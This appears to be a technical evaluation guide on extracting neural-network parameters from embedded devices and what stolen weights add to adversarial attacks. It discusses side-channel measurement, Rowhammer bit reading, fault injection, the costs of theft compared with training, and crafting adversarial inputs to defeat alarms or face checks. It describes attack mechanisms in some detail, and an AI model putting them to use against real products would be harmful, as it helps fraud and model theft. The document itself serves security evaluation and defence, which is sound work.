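VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so the difference between them suggests that depth is the main difficulty. Qaiss and colleagues describe the growth in traces as exponential. In VGG-11, the number of traces needed roughly doubled with each early layer, from 500 for the second to 5,000 for the fifth, but 20,000 were enough for all eleven. The number clearly rises with depth, but three networks are too few to predict how many traces a 50-layer network would need.

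The attack on ResNet-18 reached the second-to-last layer before it failed. By then it had used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, worth more than $5,000. The attack might have been completed with more traces, but it would have cost more.

Copies with wrong weights work because many small errors disappear. If the correct total and a slightly wrong one are both negative, ReLU turns both into zero, and rounding removes other small differences. When the researchers changed one weight in a filter by the smallest possible step, more than 80 per cent of the running sums were back to normal after a few more additions. This qualifies the warning by Joud and colleagues that errors grow from layer to layer. It also means the attacker can't use later sums to detect and correct a small mistake that has no effect on them.

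### What noise does to the attack

A small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed for the 8-layer classifier about a hundredfold. With a noise standard deviation of 4 bits, the attacker needed about 200,000 traces to get a working copy. At 8 bits, the attack took about 400,000 traces, and at 16 bits even 800,000 were not enough.

Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level by simulating BarraCUDA's conditions, including the random weights and the supplied earlier values, and adjusting the noise until the success rate matched BarraCUDA's. The resulting noise had a standard deviation of 850 bits, while a 16-bit number can contribute a signal of at most 16 bits. BarraCUDA needed millions of recordings to find weights in such noise.

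The researchers then attacked a trained EfficientNet with realistic images and no longer supplied the earlier values. With the same noise and 12.24 million traces, the attacker recovered 33.9 per cent of the first-layer weights and 1.74 per cent of the second-layer weights (5 of 288). These percentages count only exact matches, so some of the other weights may have been close. Because the weights, the images and the supplied values all changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to BarraCUDA's higher success rate.

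The noise estimate also comes from only one chip and one measurement method. Kraken gets more information from each recording by combining predictions, but Qaiss and colleagues didn't repeat their test with that method. They doubt that better equipment and more traces alone would make it practical to steal a full model, and conclude that this needs new techniques. That conclusion is reasonable for a deep 16-bit network on a graphics processor, given the evidence so far.

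It does not carry over to every microcontroller. Fillo and colleagues needed only 263 real traces to recover a 32-bit weight exactly, so the signal from a chip that does one multiplication at a time can be far clearer. Neighbouring weights that give the same rounded sum also hinder Coqueret and colleagues' method less, since it measures only whether a neuron is on. But they haven't shown that a thief can copy a model like ResNet-18 from a device either.

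Qaiss and colleagues leave integer arithmetic for future work and suggest that it may be easier to attack. An integer sum that fits in its register is exact, so neighbouring weights can't disappear through rounding as they do in the 16-bit format. The lack of variety in deep layers would remain, and 8-bit inputs have at most 256 values. Many embedded products use 8-bit integers, so their manufacturers can't treat the floating-point results as proof of safety.

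### Stealing the first layers or the leading bits

An attacker who can't recover a whole model may still be able to use part of it. In the simulations, the attacker could tell where extraction began to fail because the best guess for a weight no longer stood out from the other guesses. He could then keep the layers he had recovered and train new ones for the rest. Qaiss and colleagues found that each additional recovered layer reduced the training data he needed and made his adversarial inputs more likely to fool the victim model.

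Another approach is to steal a few bits of many weights. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) does this with Rowhammer, the software attack on DRAM. The attacker knows the victim model's architecture and runs an ordinary program on the same machine. He sees none of the model's outputs, but has up to 10 per cent of the labelled training data.

The attack uses Rowhammer to read the victim's bits without changing them. Some memory cells flip easily, but only if the cells directly above and below hold the opposite value. The attacker stores a 0 in such a cell and a 1 in the cell below it, with the victim's unknown bit in the cell above. Repeatedly accessing the rows above and below flips the 0 to a 1 if the unknown bit is 1, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The attacker reads only his own memory, so the victim model keeps working normally.

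Vulnerable cells are rare and scattered, so the attacker has to make the operating system move the victim's data repeatedly to place different bits next to them. This yields many bits but seldom complete weights. VGG-11 has about 1,056 million bits at 8 bits per weight, and Rakin and colleagues point out that an attacker who recovered 90 per cent of them would still lack more than 100 million.

How much a stolen bit reveals about a weight depends on its position. An 8-bit weight of 45 is 00101101 in binary. The first bit shows the sign, so a 0 there narrows the possible range from −128 to 127 down to 0 to 127. Knowing that the second bit is also 0 leaves 0 to 63, and a third bit of 1 leaves 32 to 63. The last bit alone would reveal only that the number is odd. Rakin and colleagues therefore use a bit only if they also have all the bits before it.

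They then train a surrogate model on the data they have, within the limits set by the stolen bits. Training minimises

classification error + λ × (sum of distances between the weights and the midpoints of their ranges)

where λ (lambda) determines how strongly the second part counts. In the example, the range 32 to 63 has a midpoint of 47.5, close to the true 45. If training pushes a weight out of its range, the program moves it back to the edge. It leaves fully recovered weights unchanged and lets those without a usable bit vary freely. In the last training rounds it drops the midpoint term and the range limits for a final adjustment.

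Rakin and colleagues tested the method on VGG-11 and three residual networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and Wide-ResNet-28), using the CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 image sets and a set of traffic signs. The surrogates for the residual networks exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR10. Correlation analysis could not fully recover a ResNet-18 in simulation, and all three residual networks are at least about that deep, so stealing bits from memory can help with models that measurement cannot fully recover. However, the surrogates' accuracy comes partly from the thief's own training data, so it isn't evidence that he recovered the original weights.

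DeepSteal suits shared servers better than most embedded products. The attacker needs DRAM that is vulnerable to Rowhammer and permission to run a program on the same machine as the model. An attacker can't run a program on a camera that is restricted to the manufacturer's software, and a small microcontroller may have no DRAM.

Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of partial theft to embedded models in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*. Their attacker, too, has only limited access to similar training data and uses the stolen bits to train a substitute. CEA, the French research organisation where the team works, describes the principle for microcontrollers with flash memory in *Tighter AI requirements call for new safety and security assessment tools*. The attacker injects faults that set a bit to 1 and compares the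 model's decisions with and without the fault.

If the bit was already 1, the fault changes nothing, which cryptographers call a safe error. If it was 0, the weight changes and the model may give a different answer. In the earlier example of a weight of 45, setting the first bit to 1 turns the weight into −83, which could easily change the model's decision for some inputs. Setting the second-to-last bit to 1 turns it into 47, which probably won't change the decision.

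If the model's decision changes, the bit must therefore have been 0, provided the fault hit only that bit. An unchanged decision is weaker evidence that the bit was 1, because a 0 bit may not have mattered for that particular input. The attacker therefore has to try several inputs, preferably ones close to the model's decision boundary. The method works best for the leading bits, which are also the most useful for training a surrogate.

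The effort grows with the number of weights. The CIFAR10 network has 1,249,802 parameters, each with one leading bit. At one faulted run per second and one input per bit, testing all these bits would take two weeks, and every additional input per bit would add another two. The attacker also needs to see the model's decisions and target individual bits, which requires laboratory equipment such as a laser, but doesn't have to run software on the device or pick up a signal from its calculations.

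### Fine-tuned public models

How much a thief has to steal also depends on how much of the model is secret. Many developers take a public model and train it further for their own task, which is called fine-tuning. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the public model only needs to steal what fine-tuning changed. They are referring to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

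A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix contains about 4.2 million weights. A typical LoRA addition is the product of two narrow matrices, for example one of 2,048 by 8 and one of 8 by 2,048. Together these contain 32,768 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the original. If the device stores the two narrow matrices separately, the attacker can download everything else.

The attacker saves less if the developer merges the addition into the public matrix before installing the model, because fine-tuning may then have changed all 4.2 million weights slightly. The attacker knows the approximate value of each weight but has to distinguish it from nearby values, which is the task correlation analysis does worst in 16-bit arithmetic.

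Kraken doesn't demonstrate such a theft, because in its language-model experiment the researchers supplied seven of the eight weights that contribute to each stored result. A real attacker would have to guess the combined effect of those seven and the eighth weight, which gives up to 2^44 (about 18 trillion) combinations, roughly 500 million times as many as BarraCUDA tested for each 16-bit weight. Horvath and colleagues consider this feasible for someone with enough computing power, but the method also requires the attacker to vary one input while holding the other seven constant. An attacker can't do that with a language model, because it converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers. The researchers suggest that an attacker would have to measure the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores instead.

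An embedded image classifier could be a more realistic target if its developer took a public network and retrained only the last layer. The attacker could calculate that layer's inputs exactly from the public part, so errors from earlier layers wouldn't carry over. In the small classifier that Qaiss and colleagues attacked, the last layer has 1,280 weights (ten neurons with 128 inputs each), and without noise it was among the quickest to recover. At BarraCUDA's six minutes per weight, the computing would take a little over five days. None of these studies tried this on a real device. Still, an evaluator estimating the effort of a theft should count only the weights that the attacker can't download.

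## Work out what a copy is worth to the thief

A thief gains only what he would otherwise have to spend on a comparable model, and computing may be the smallest part of that. Papers on parameter theft usually argue that models are worth stealing because they are expensive to train. *Double Strike* (2026), which attacks a side-channel protection for neural networks, gives a training time of up to several weeks on expensive hardware, while *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) gives about five minutes for a standard training run of ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images.

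### What the parameters save and what they leave to do

A complete copy spares the thief from collecting examples, labelling them and training on them. It also spares the thief the owner's discarded trial runs, and there can be many of these before the final one. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) reports training 1,273 small image networks at about 2.5 hours each, not counting preliminary experiments.

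Barbaza and colleagues also list "specialized feature engineering" among the insights that a model embodies. This means choosing and transforming the data before the network receives it, often in ordinary code that stolen weights don't include. Jordan's program, for example, subtracts 0.4914 from each red value (on a scale from 0 to 1) and divides the result by 0.2470, so a red value of 0.74 enters the network as about 1, and a value of 0 as about −2. A thief who fed the raw values into the stolen network would get unreliable answers. These two constants are easy to guess for a public dataset, but a vibration sensor may first filter its signal and convert it into frequencies, using settings that only its firmware contains.

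| Cost of a competing product | With a complete copy of the parameters |
|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | Saved for this version of the model |
| Training runs, including failed ones | Saved |
| Expertise in design and training | Mostly saved, but the thief doesn't learn how to repeat the training |
| Input processing | Remains, unless the thief also takes the firmware |
| Updates | Remain, and the thief has no training data for them |
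| Customer support | Remains |
| Safety or medical certification | Remains, because the thief's product needs its own approval |
| Right to sell | Remains |

The thief's lack of training data matters most when conditions change. If customers start using a new type of bearing, the owner can add recordings of it to the old ones and train again. The thief has to collect data or wait for the owner to update the model and steal the new version.

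### Why one theft is enough

Every unit normally carries the same weights, so the thief has to succeed only once, even if the manufacturer gives each device its own encryption key. That key stops him from moving an encrypted file to another unit, but not from using weights he has already recovered.

The thief can therefore choose the easiest unit to attack. If the manufacturer runs the same model on a new board with a protected chip and on an older board without one, the older board determines the cost of the theft. An evaluator who tests only the newest version can badly overestimate that cost. The exception is a model that keeps learning on each device. The thief then gets one customer's version, though it may still be good enough to sell.

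A chip maker that plants a Trojan like the one Barbaza and colleagues built spreads its costs further, over the models of every company that buys the chip.

### The thief's condition

For a thief who wants a working product, stealing is cheaper than building if

T + A + p × L < B

T is the cost of the theft, including equipment, specialists and ruined devices. A is the cost of adapting the copy to the thief's own product. L is what he loses if the owner catches him and wins in court, and p is the probability of that. B is the cost of building a comparable model.

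B is what the thief would have to spend to build a similar model now, regardless of what the owner spent. If he can license one for less, the licence fee replaces B. At the Face++ prices that Sun and colleagues cited in 2020, three years of an offline licence would cost $150,000 to $600,000.

The attack may also fail. If it succeeds with probability s and the thief has to repeat a failed attempt in full, he spends T / s on average, or 2T for an attack that works half the time.

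### A network trained on public data

Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attack on ResNet-18 that was unfinished after about 2,400 GPU-hours. They priced it using a server with eight comparable GPUs at $17.274 per hour. That is about $2.16 per GPU-hour, or $5,182 for the 2,400 GPU-hours.

At the same price, five minutes of training cost 18 cents. Jordan timed the training on an A100, which is faster than the RTX 3090 that Qaiss and colleagues used. Even if training took ten times as long on the RTX 3090, it would cost less than $2. The newly trained model would also be more accurate than the stolen one, since Jordan cites 95.55 per cent accuracy for a standard ResNet-18 and the victim model reached 92.59 per cent.

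A competitor who doesn't need ResNet-18 can spend even less. Jordan's own network has 1.97 million parameters, compared with about 11 million for ResNet-18, and reaches 94 per cent after less than four seconds of training. That score depends on averaging the network's predictions over six slightly different versions of each picture, which may be too slow on a small device. With one version per picture, the network scores 93.2 per cent, which is still higher than the victim's score.

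*EfficientTrain* (2022) gives times for training larger networks on ImageNet, a public set of 1.3 million images. The times are for RTX 3090 cards, so they need no adjustment for card type.

| Task | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.16 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished theft of ResNet-18 (11 million weights) | 2,400 | $5,182 |
| Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 | 0.08 | $0.18 |
| Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet (26 million weights) | 205 | $443 |
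| Training ConvNeXt-Base on ImageNet (89 million weights) | 997 | $2,153 |

Trial runs add to the cost of training, but training ResNet-18 1,273 times, the number of runs in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, would cost $229, still less than the computing cost of the theft. If each run took 2.5 hours, as in that paper, the total would be about $6,900, more than the computing cost of the theft, but few developers would need that many runs for a ten-class image classifier.

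The $5,182 also leaves out most of what a real thief would pay for. The simulation supplied noise-free traces, so the figure excludes equipment, laboratory time and the additional recordings needed to overcome noise. Qaiss and colleagues also didn't try to extract the parameters of the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values between the other layers. For this network, T is therefore far larger than B, even without any legal risk.

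Data licensing can raise B. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* notes that CIFAR10 has no explicit licence and that ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial research and education, so a company that wants to sell its model may have to pay for other images. Stealing a model would hardly solve that problem, particularly if the model was trained on the same images.

### Labelled images saved by a partial theft

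Qaiss and colleagues measured how much labelled data a thief saves by keeping the recovered early layers and training only the rest. They used up to 50,000 labelled CIFAR10 images, with equal numbers from each class, and looked for the smallest set that brought the new model within 1.1 percentage points of the victim's accuracy.

| Network | Layers | Victim's accuracy | Accuracy the new model had to reach |
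|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR10 classifier | 8 | 84.45% | 83.35% |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 92.78% | 91.68% |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 92.59% | 91.49% |

For all three networks, each further group of recovered layers substantially reduced the number of labelled images required. The value of that saving depends on the price of a label. Suppose the stolen layers of ResNet-18 made all 50,000 labels unnecessary, which is more than the experiment showed. The thief would still have spent $5,182 on computing, so he would save money only if a label cost more than about 10 cents. If an expert had to provide each label, at an assumed $50, saving 104 labels would cover the computing cost. The thief could also spend less by stopping the attack earlier, because the first layers need the fewest traces.

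The attack's own need for data reduces this gain. Each trace in the simulation came from a different image, and realistic images worked better than random ones. The 200,000 traces for ResNet-18 therefore required four times as many images as the 50,000 in CIFAR10's training set, although the images didn't need labels. Qaiss and colleagues could draw on CIFAR-5M, a public set of 5 million similar images, but a thief who attacks a model for rare medical scans has no such supply.

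The researchers also compared starting from the stolen layers with training from scratch. Many developers would instead start from a free public network, whose early layers already detect edges and textures. The experiment doesn't show how much the stolen layers would save over a public network. The advantage would probably be largest for unusual inputs, such as vibration or radar signals, for which the thief may find no suitable public network.

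### A sensor trained on scarce data

For the vibration sensor described earlier, the data is the expensive part. Every amount in the following example is assumed, to show how the condition works. The competitor would have to run 400 bearings to destruction on a test rig and record each one as it fails.

| Building the model | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Running 400 bearings to failure, at $1,000 each | $400,000 |
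| Labelling by an engineer, at $200 per bearing | $80,000 |
| Design and testing | $60,000 |
| Computing | $500 |
| **Total (B)** | **$540,500** |

| Stealing the model | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Two specialists for six months, at $15,000 each per month | $180,000 |
| Measurement equipment | $70,000 |
| Sensors to experiment on, and realistic inputs for them | $10,000 |
| **Theft (T)** | **$260,000** |
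| **Adaptation, including the input processing (A)** | **$60,000** |

Theft and adaptation together cost $320,000, which is $220,500 less than building a model. If losing in court would cost the competitor an assumed $2 million, he breaks even when the probability of losing is about 11 per cent. At 5 per cent, the expected legal loss is $100,000 and theft saves him $120,500. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is $400,000 and he would do better to build his own.

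The result depends just as much on how often the attack works. If it succeeded half the time, theft and adaptation would cost $580,000 on average, more than building the model, even without legal risk. The competitor needs a success rate above 54 per cent to gain anything. No published attack has taken a complete model from a sealed product, so a competitor has little basis for assuming such a rate.

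The price of lawful data matters as much. If the competitor could buy or download recordings for half the bearings at little or no cost, B would fall to $300,500 and theft would no longer pay. An evaluator should therefore first ask the product team what a competitor would have to spend to collect the data today. Computing is less than 0.1 per cent of B in this example, so a precise figure for the training cost would barely improve the estimate.

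### Public models and falling prices

Many embedded models are adapted versions of public ones, so critics of the usual claim can argue that most of a model's value was never secret. Horvath and colleagues reply that adaptation also makes the thief's work easier, because he only has to recover the weights that changed. This lowers T, but B falls as well, because a competitor can download the same public model and adapt it himself, and his only large expense may be the data. Stealing the adapted part makes sense if the owner used thousands of recordings that nobody else has, but there is little to gain if the owner used photographs that anyone could take.

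Models also lose value quickly. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cites a benchmark in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from about $1,100 in October 2017 to $7.43 in 2020. Better methods account for part of the fall in such costs. Jordan reports that the best CIFAR10 network in 2011 was 80.5 per cent accurate and took 26 times as much arithmetic to train as Jordan's own network, which is 94 per cent accurate. If extracting a model takes a year, the thief may be able to train a better one in that time for a few dollars.

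But these figures cover only the cost of computing on data that already exists. A 150-fold fall in that cost would save the competitor in the bearing example less than $500, because he would still have to wait just as long for his bearings to fail. Scarce data can become relatively more valuable as training gets cheaper, since it is then the main difference between companies' products.

The most expensive models are currently the hardest to steal by measurement. Horvath and colleagues note that some models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but those are much larger than any network that a published physical attack has recovered in full. The small networks that attackers can copy are often cheap to train, so hardware theft is most likely to be profitable when the model is small but was built on expensive data.

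### Trade-secret law and ownership marks

The legal term, p × L, depends heavily on how the thief got the model. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, generally let a company buy a product, take it apart and study it, unless a contract, such as a licence agreement, or another duty forbids this. A competitor who measures a sensor bought in a shop may therefore face a smaller legal risk than one who bribes an employee. But if he breaks encryption, he may violate separate laws against circumventing copy protection.

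Both laws protect information only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Locking the memory and encrypting the model can therefore help the owner in court, even if the thief got past them. An owner who shipped the weights in a readable file would have a weaker claim.

The owner also has to prove that the competitor copied the model, and a watermark can help. One method is to train the model to give secretly chosen wrong answers to a few strange inputs. Suppose a classifier with ten classes has 20 such inputs, and an independently trained model matches each chosen answer with a probability of one in ten. If the matches are independent, the chance that it matches all 20 is one in 10^20. For a sensor with only a green and a red light, the chance would be about one in a million, so matching all 20 would still be strong evidence of copying.

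A thief who copies every parameter exactly also copies the mark, but one who recovers only the early layers and trains the rest may lose it unintentionally. A thief can also retrain the copy to try to remove the mark, which adds to A and may require data the thief doesn't have. To check for the mark, the owner must be able to feed the chosen inputs into the competitor's product, whose input processing may alter them.

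In the bearing example, raising p from 5 to 20 per cent would make theft unprofitable, but a mark raises p only if the copying was unlawful. If the competitor bought the sensor legally and no contract or other law prohibited the analysis, the owner might be able to use the mark to prove the copying but have no way to stop it.

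## Work out what stolen parameters add to adversarial inputs

A fraudster who wants to pass a face check can use a stolen copy of the model to make adversarial inputs. The copy saves him no development costs, because he has no product to sell. Attackers can also make adversarial inputs without stealing anything, so the value of the stolen parameters to him depends on how much easier they make the task.

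### Following the gradient

Suppose a device raises an alarm whenever this score is above zero:

score = 0.5 × a − 0.3 × b + 0.8 × c − 0.35

With inputs of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.12 and the alarm sounds. An attacker wants to push the score below zero but may change each input by at most 0.1. Lowering a by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.05, and lowering c by 0.1 reduces it by 0.08. Because b has a negative weight, the attacker raises it by 0.1, which reduces the score by another 0.03. Together, these changes bring the score down by 0.16 to −0.04, which silences the alarm.

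The gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes with each input. For this simple score it is just the list of weights: 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, uses only the signs:

altered input = input + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε is now the largest permitted change to any one input. In the example, the loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers inputs with positive weights and raises inputs with negative weights.

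| What the attacker knows | Changes to a, b and c | Change in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three weights | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| The second weight with the wrong sign | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| The third weight with the wrong sign | −0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0 | 0.12 |

Only the attacker in the first row succeeds. Errors in the size of a weight don't weaken the attack here as long as the sign is right, so an attacker who had stolen only the three signs would do just as well.

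An attacker who knows less about the weights can compensate by changing the inputs more. With all the weights, he needs to change each input by just over 0.075 (0.12 / 1.6). If he has the wrong sign for the second weight, he needs just over 0.12. Success rates therefore mean little unless the permitted change is also reported, and a high limit can hide the advantage of having the parameters.

Knowing the signs matters far more for images, where many tiny changes add up. A similar score for a CIFAR10 picture would cover 3,072 values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3 per cent, moves the score by 0.96 if all the signs are right. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017.

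In a network, the gradient depends on the weights of every layer and on which neurons are on. If the example neuron from the first section is on and the next layer multiplies its output by 0.6, the neuron adds 0.6 times its weights to the gradient, or 0.3, −0.24 and 0.9. If it is off, it adds nothing. An attacker with the parameters can calculate the whole gradient by working backwards from the output, which takes about as long as a few ordinary runs of the network.

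Neurons switch on and off as the input changes, so one large step can go in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. It recalculates the gradient after each one and pulls back any value that has left the permitted range.

### Nearly complete copies

Coqueret and colleagues recovered copies of the victim models with the help of electromagnetic traces, made adversarial inputs on the copies, and tested those inputs on the victim models. The abstract of their 2026 version still gives the transfer rates from the 2024 preprint, 95.8 and 96.7 per cent, but the results section gives different figures, which are the ones to cite.

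| Victim model | PGD | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 935,370 parameters | 98.04% | 98.71% | 89.61% |
| Fully connected, 1,721,802 parameters | 97.48% | 98.40% | 90.27% |
| Shortened MobileNetV1, 5,234 parameters | 98.62% | 97.30% | 98.01% |

PGD could change each value by up to 8/255 over 40 steps. The basic iterative method (BIM) took at most four steps of 0.005, so it could change each value by at most 0.02, or about 5/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) has no fixed limit per value and searches for the smallest total change that produces a wrong answer.

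C&W looks for the smallest change that fools the copy, which may explain its lower transfer rates for the two fully connected networks. An input that only just fools the copy can still fall on the correct side of the victim's slightly different decision boundary, whereas PGD keeps changing the input after the copy is fooled. This explanation doesn't fit MobileNet, where 98 per cent of the C&W inputs transferred even though the copy had the lowest fidelity of the three.

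A copy can therefore be more useful to this attacker than its fidelity on ordinary pictures suggests. The MobileNet copy's errors were mainly in its last layer, and its hidden layers apparently supplied a good enough gradient for making adversarial inputs.

Coqueret and colleagues describe the rates as close to white-box performance but don't give white-box rates for the same networks. They also report no transfer rate for the MobileNet surrogate they trained from queries alone. Their results show that an accurate copy is enough for the attack, but not how much the theft added. The transfer rates, like the fidelity figures, assume error-free readings of whether a neuron is on.

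An evaluator who compares such figures across papers should check how each paper defines them. Coqueret and colleagues use "accuracy under attack" for the share of altered inputs that fool the victim, although the term sounds like the share that the victim still gets right. The evaluator should also check whether a rate includes pictures that the victim got wrong before they were altered.

### Approximate and partial copies

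In simulations of an 8-layer CIFAR10 classifier, Qaiss and colleagues compared adversarial inputs made with the victim's own parameters, with copies recovered by correlation analysis, and with a surrogate trained on CIFAR10 without any stolen weights. They ran PGD for 75 steps with a permitted change of 5/255. Inputs made with the victim's own parameters succeeded more often than those made with the surrogate.

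Once the attacker had enough traces to make a copy as accurate as the victim's network (5,000 or 20,000, depending on the leakage model), the copy worked as well as the victim's own parameters for crafting adversarial inputs. An attacker therefore doesn't need the exact weights, at least for a small network and without measurement noise.

The surrogate in this experiment was a strong baseline because the attacker could train it on the same public pictures as the victim model. If the victim model were trained on private recordings, the attacker's surrogate would be weaker, so stealing the parameters would probably help more.

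With only the early layers, an attacker can calculate part of the gradient exactly:

gradient = sum over first-layer neurons of (neuron's influence on the score × neuron's weights)

The influence is the rate at which the score changes with the neuron's output, and it depends on the later layers. Suppose a first layer has two neurons, both on. The first has weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 1.5, and the second has weights of −0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. If their true influences are 0.6 and 0.3, the gradient is 0.24, −0.06 and 0.93. A thief who has stolen these weights but trained his own later layers might estimate both influences at 0.4, which gives 0.12, 0.08 and 0.64.

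He gets the second sign wrong, but that input has the least effect on the score. As long as both neurons stay on, a one-step attack using his estimate moves the score by 1.11 × ε, which is 90 per cent of the 1.23 × ε that the true gradient would give.

Qaiss and colleagues found the same tendency in all three of their networks. The more of the network they retrained, the closer the success rate fell to that of an ordinary surrogate. They used the median rate of three models for each number of recovered layers.

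However, the simulated attacker had noise-free traces. With realistic noise, he could not reliably recover even the first layer, so stealing part of a model from a graphics processor by correlation analysis would probably give him little advantage over using a surrogate model.

The DeepSteal attack by Rakin and colleagues recovers the leading bits of many weights rather than whole layers. The first of these bits is the sign, the most useful bit in the alarm example. Coqueret and colleagues took their PGD settings from this work and report that their own copies outperformed the DeepSteal surrogate, even though the surrogate was trained with some of the real data. But the two groups attacked different networks, and a deep residual network may be a harder target than a shortened MobileNet.

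### Attacks without the parameters

An attacker who sees the model's scores can measure the gradient instead of calculating it. He runs the model twice, once with an input raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h:

gradient for one input ≈ (score with input + h, minus score with input − h) / 2h

In the alarm example, raising and lowering the first input by 0.01 gives scores of 0.125 and 0.115. Dividing the 0.01 difference between the scores by the 0.02 difference between the inputs gives 0.5, the first weight. A CIFAR10 picture has 3,072 values, so measuring the whole gradient once takes 6,144 runs, two for each value. Practical methods use fewer runs by measuring only some of the inputs at each step.

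This fails on a device that outputs only its decision, because a tiny change in the input almost never alters the decision. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Coqueret and Sentieys, 2023) solves the problem by recovering the scores from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The target was an 8-bit network for reading handwritten digits, running on an ARM Cortex-M7 with the open-source software NNOM.

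The network's last step, softmax, turns ten scores into probabilities. NNOM begins this step by loading the scores one at a time to find the largest, and each load leaks information about the score. The researchers recorded 1.9 million traces on an open device to learn what each score value looks like in a trace. They modified the device's software to make all values occur equally often, because a trained classifier produces low scores much more often than high ones.

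They then trained a neural network on these traces, and it identified all ten of the victim model's scores from five traces of the same input. They passed the scores to ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), an existing program that searches for adversarial inputs using measured gradients. The attacker needs to know the chip and the software, but not the parameters, the architecture or even the final label.

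For comparison, Coqueret and Sentieys trained a surrogate on the victim's answers and attacked it with BIM.

| | Recovered scores and direct search | Surrogate trained on the victim's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs that fooled the victim | 100% | 56.61% |
| Average total change to the picture | 7.54 | 5.80 |
| Runs of the model | 1.9 million | 6,000 |

ZOO's rate is 100 per cent because it works on the victim itself, so every adversarial input it finds fools the victim by definition. The researchers note that 10,000 steps are sometimes too few to find one. ZOO also made larger changes to the inputs, and more of the surrogate's inputs might have succeeded with changes of that size. On the other hand, the surrogate had the victim's architecture and a tenth of the training data, which a real attacker might lack.

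The changes were large in both cases. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 784 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a total of 7.54 is about 0.27 per pixel, compared with 0.03 for a limit of 8/255, and anyone looking at the digit would notice it. Coqueret and Sentieys suspect that the changes were large because the inputs are rounded to 8 bits, which forces an attacker to make larger changes before they have any effect.

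An attacker can also craft adversarial inputs using only the model's decision. In a boundary attack, he starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the picture he wants, keeping only the steps that leave the answer wrong. If the device displays its decision, even recovering the scores may therefore be unnecessary. Coqueret and Sentieys left the comparison with boundary attacks for future work.

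### What the theft still adds

These alternatives show that an attacker can make adversarial inputs without the parameters. Stealing the parameters can still save runs of the model, but only if the attacker wants many adversarial inputs. Both side-channel methods ran on the same type of board, so they can be roughly compared. Stealing the shortened MobileNet would take about 5.2 million traces at 13 per reading, after which each adversarial input takes only computing time. Recovering scores takes 1.9 million traces for preparation and up to 50,000 for each adversarial input.

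On these figures, stealing the parameters is worthwhile only if the attacker wants more than about 65 adversarial inputs, so someone who wants one forged face has little reason to extract a whole network. The two victim models differ, so the true threshold could be quite different. The preparation for recovering scores also works for other models on the same chip and software, which makes theft even less attractive to an attacker who targets several products.

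Stolen parameters also let an attacker prepare out of sight, which helps if he has only temporary access to the device. Somebody who had a border camera in a workshop for a few weeks could extract the parameters, return the camera and prepare the attack months later, provided the owner had not updated the model. An attacker who can buy the product doesn't gain this advantage, because he can run his own unit at home as often as he likes.

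How much first-attempt reliability matters also depends on access. A transfer rate of 98 per cent is much better than 57 per cent if the attacker gets one try at a border crossing. But if he owns an identical unit, he can make several candidate images on a surrogate model and test them at home. If each has a 56.61 per cent chance of working and the chances are independent, at least one of five will work 98.5 per cent of the time. The chances are probably not fully independent, since some images are harder to alter than others, but he can also make more than five.

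Stolen parameters therefore most help an attacker who can get hold of the device only once, can't keep it and can't risk a failed attempt. This description fits a state service or a well-funded criminal group better than a fraudster with a phone.

### From a test picture to a camera

All of these experiments fed altered digital images directly into a network. An attacker trying to defeat a camera in the field can usually change only the scene, for instance with a printed mask, a sticker or a light. The camera distorts these changes before they reach the model, and a pattern that shifts pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255 could easily disappear in ordinary variations of light.

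A physical attacker can instead make a large change to a small area, using a patch. In the earlier example with 3,072 equally large weights, changing 5 per cent of the values by half the brightness range moves the score by 0.77, nearly as much as the 0.96 from a faint change everywhere, so a patch can be effective. But the transfer rates reported for faint changes across a whole picture don't show how often a patch designed using a copy of the model would fool the victim.

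The patch also has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. One way to do this is to simulate many views and follow the average of their gradients. With 1,000 views, measuring the effect of every value in a CIFAR10-sized picture would take 6.1 million runs for a single step, or about a week at ten runs per second. An attacker with the parameters can calculate the same step in seconds on an ordinary graphics card. Stolen parameters may therefore help more against a real camera than in the benchmarks. A surrogate is just as fast, though, so stolen parameters are only an improvement on it if they give a more accurate gradient.

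In a benchmark with ten classes, an attack usually counts as a success if the model gives any of the nine wrong answers. The fraudster needs a particular wrong answer, such as identifying him as a certain customer. If the product also compares several frames or asks him to turn his head, fooling the network once isn't enough. Attacks on real products sometimes succeed anyway, as when Tencent's researchers misled a Tesla with markings on the road.

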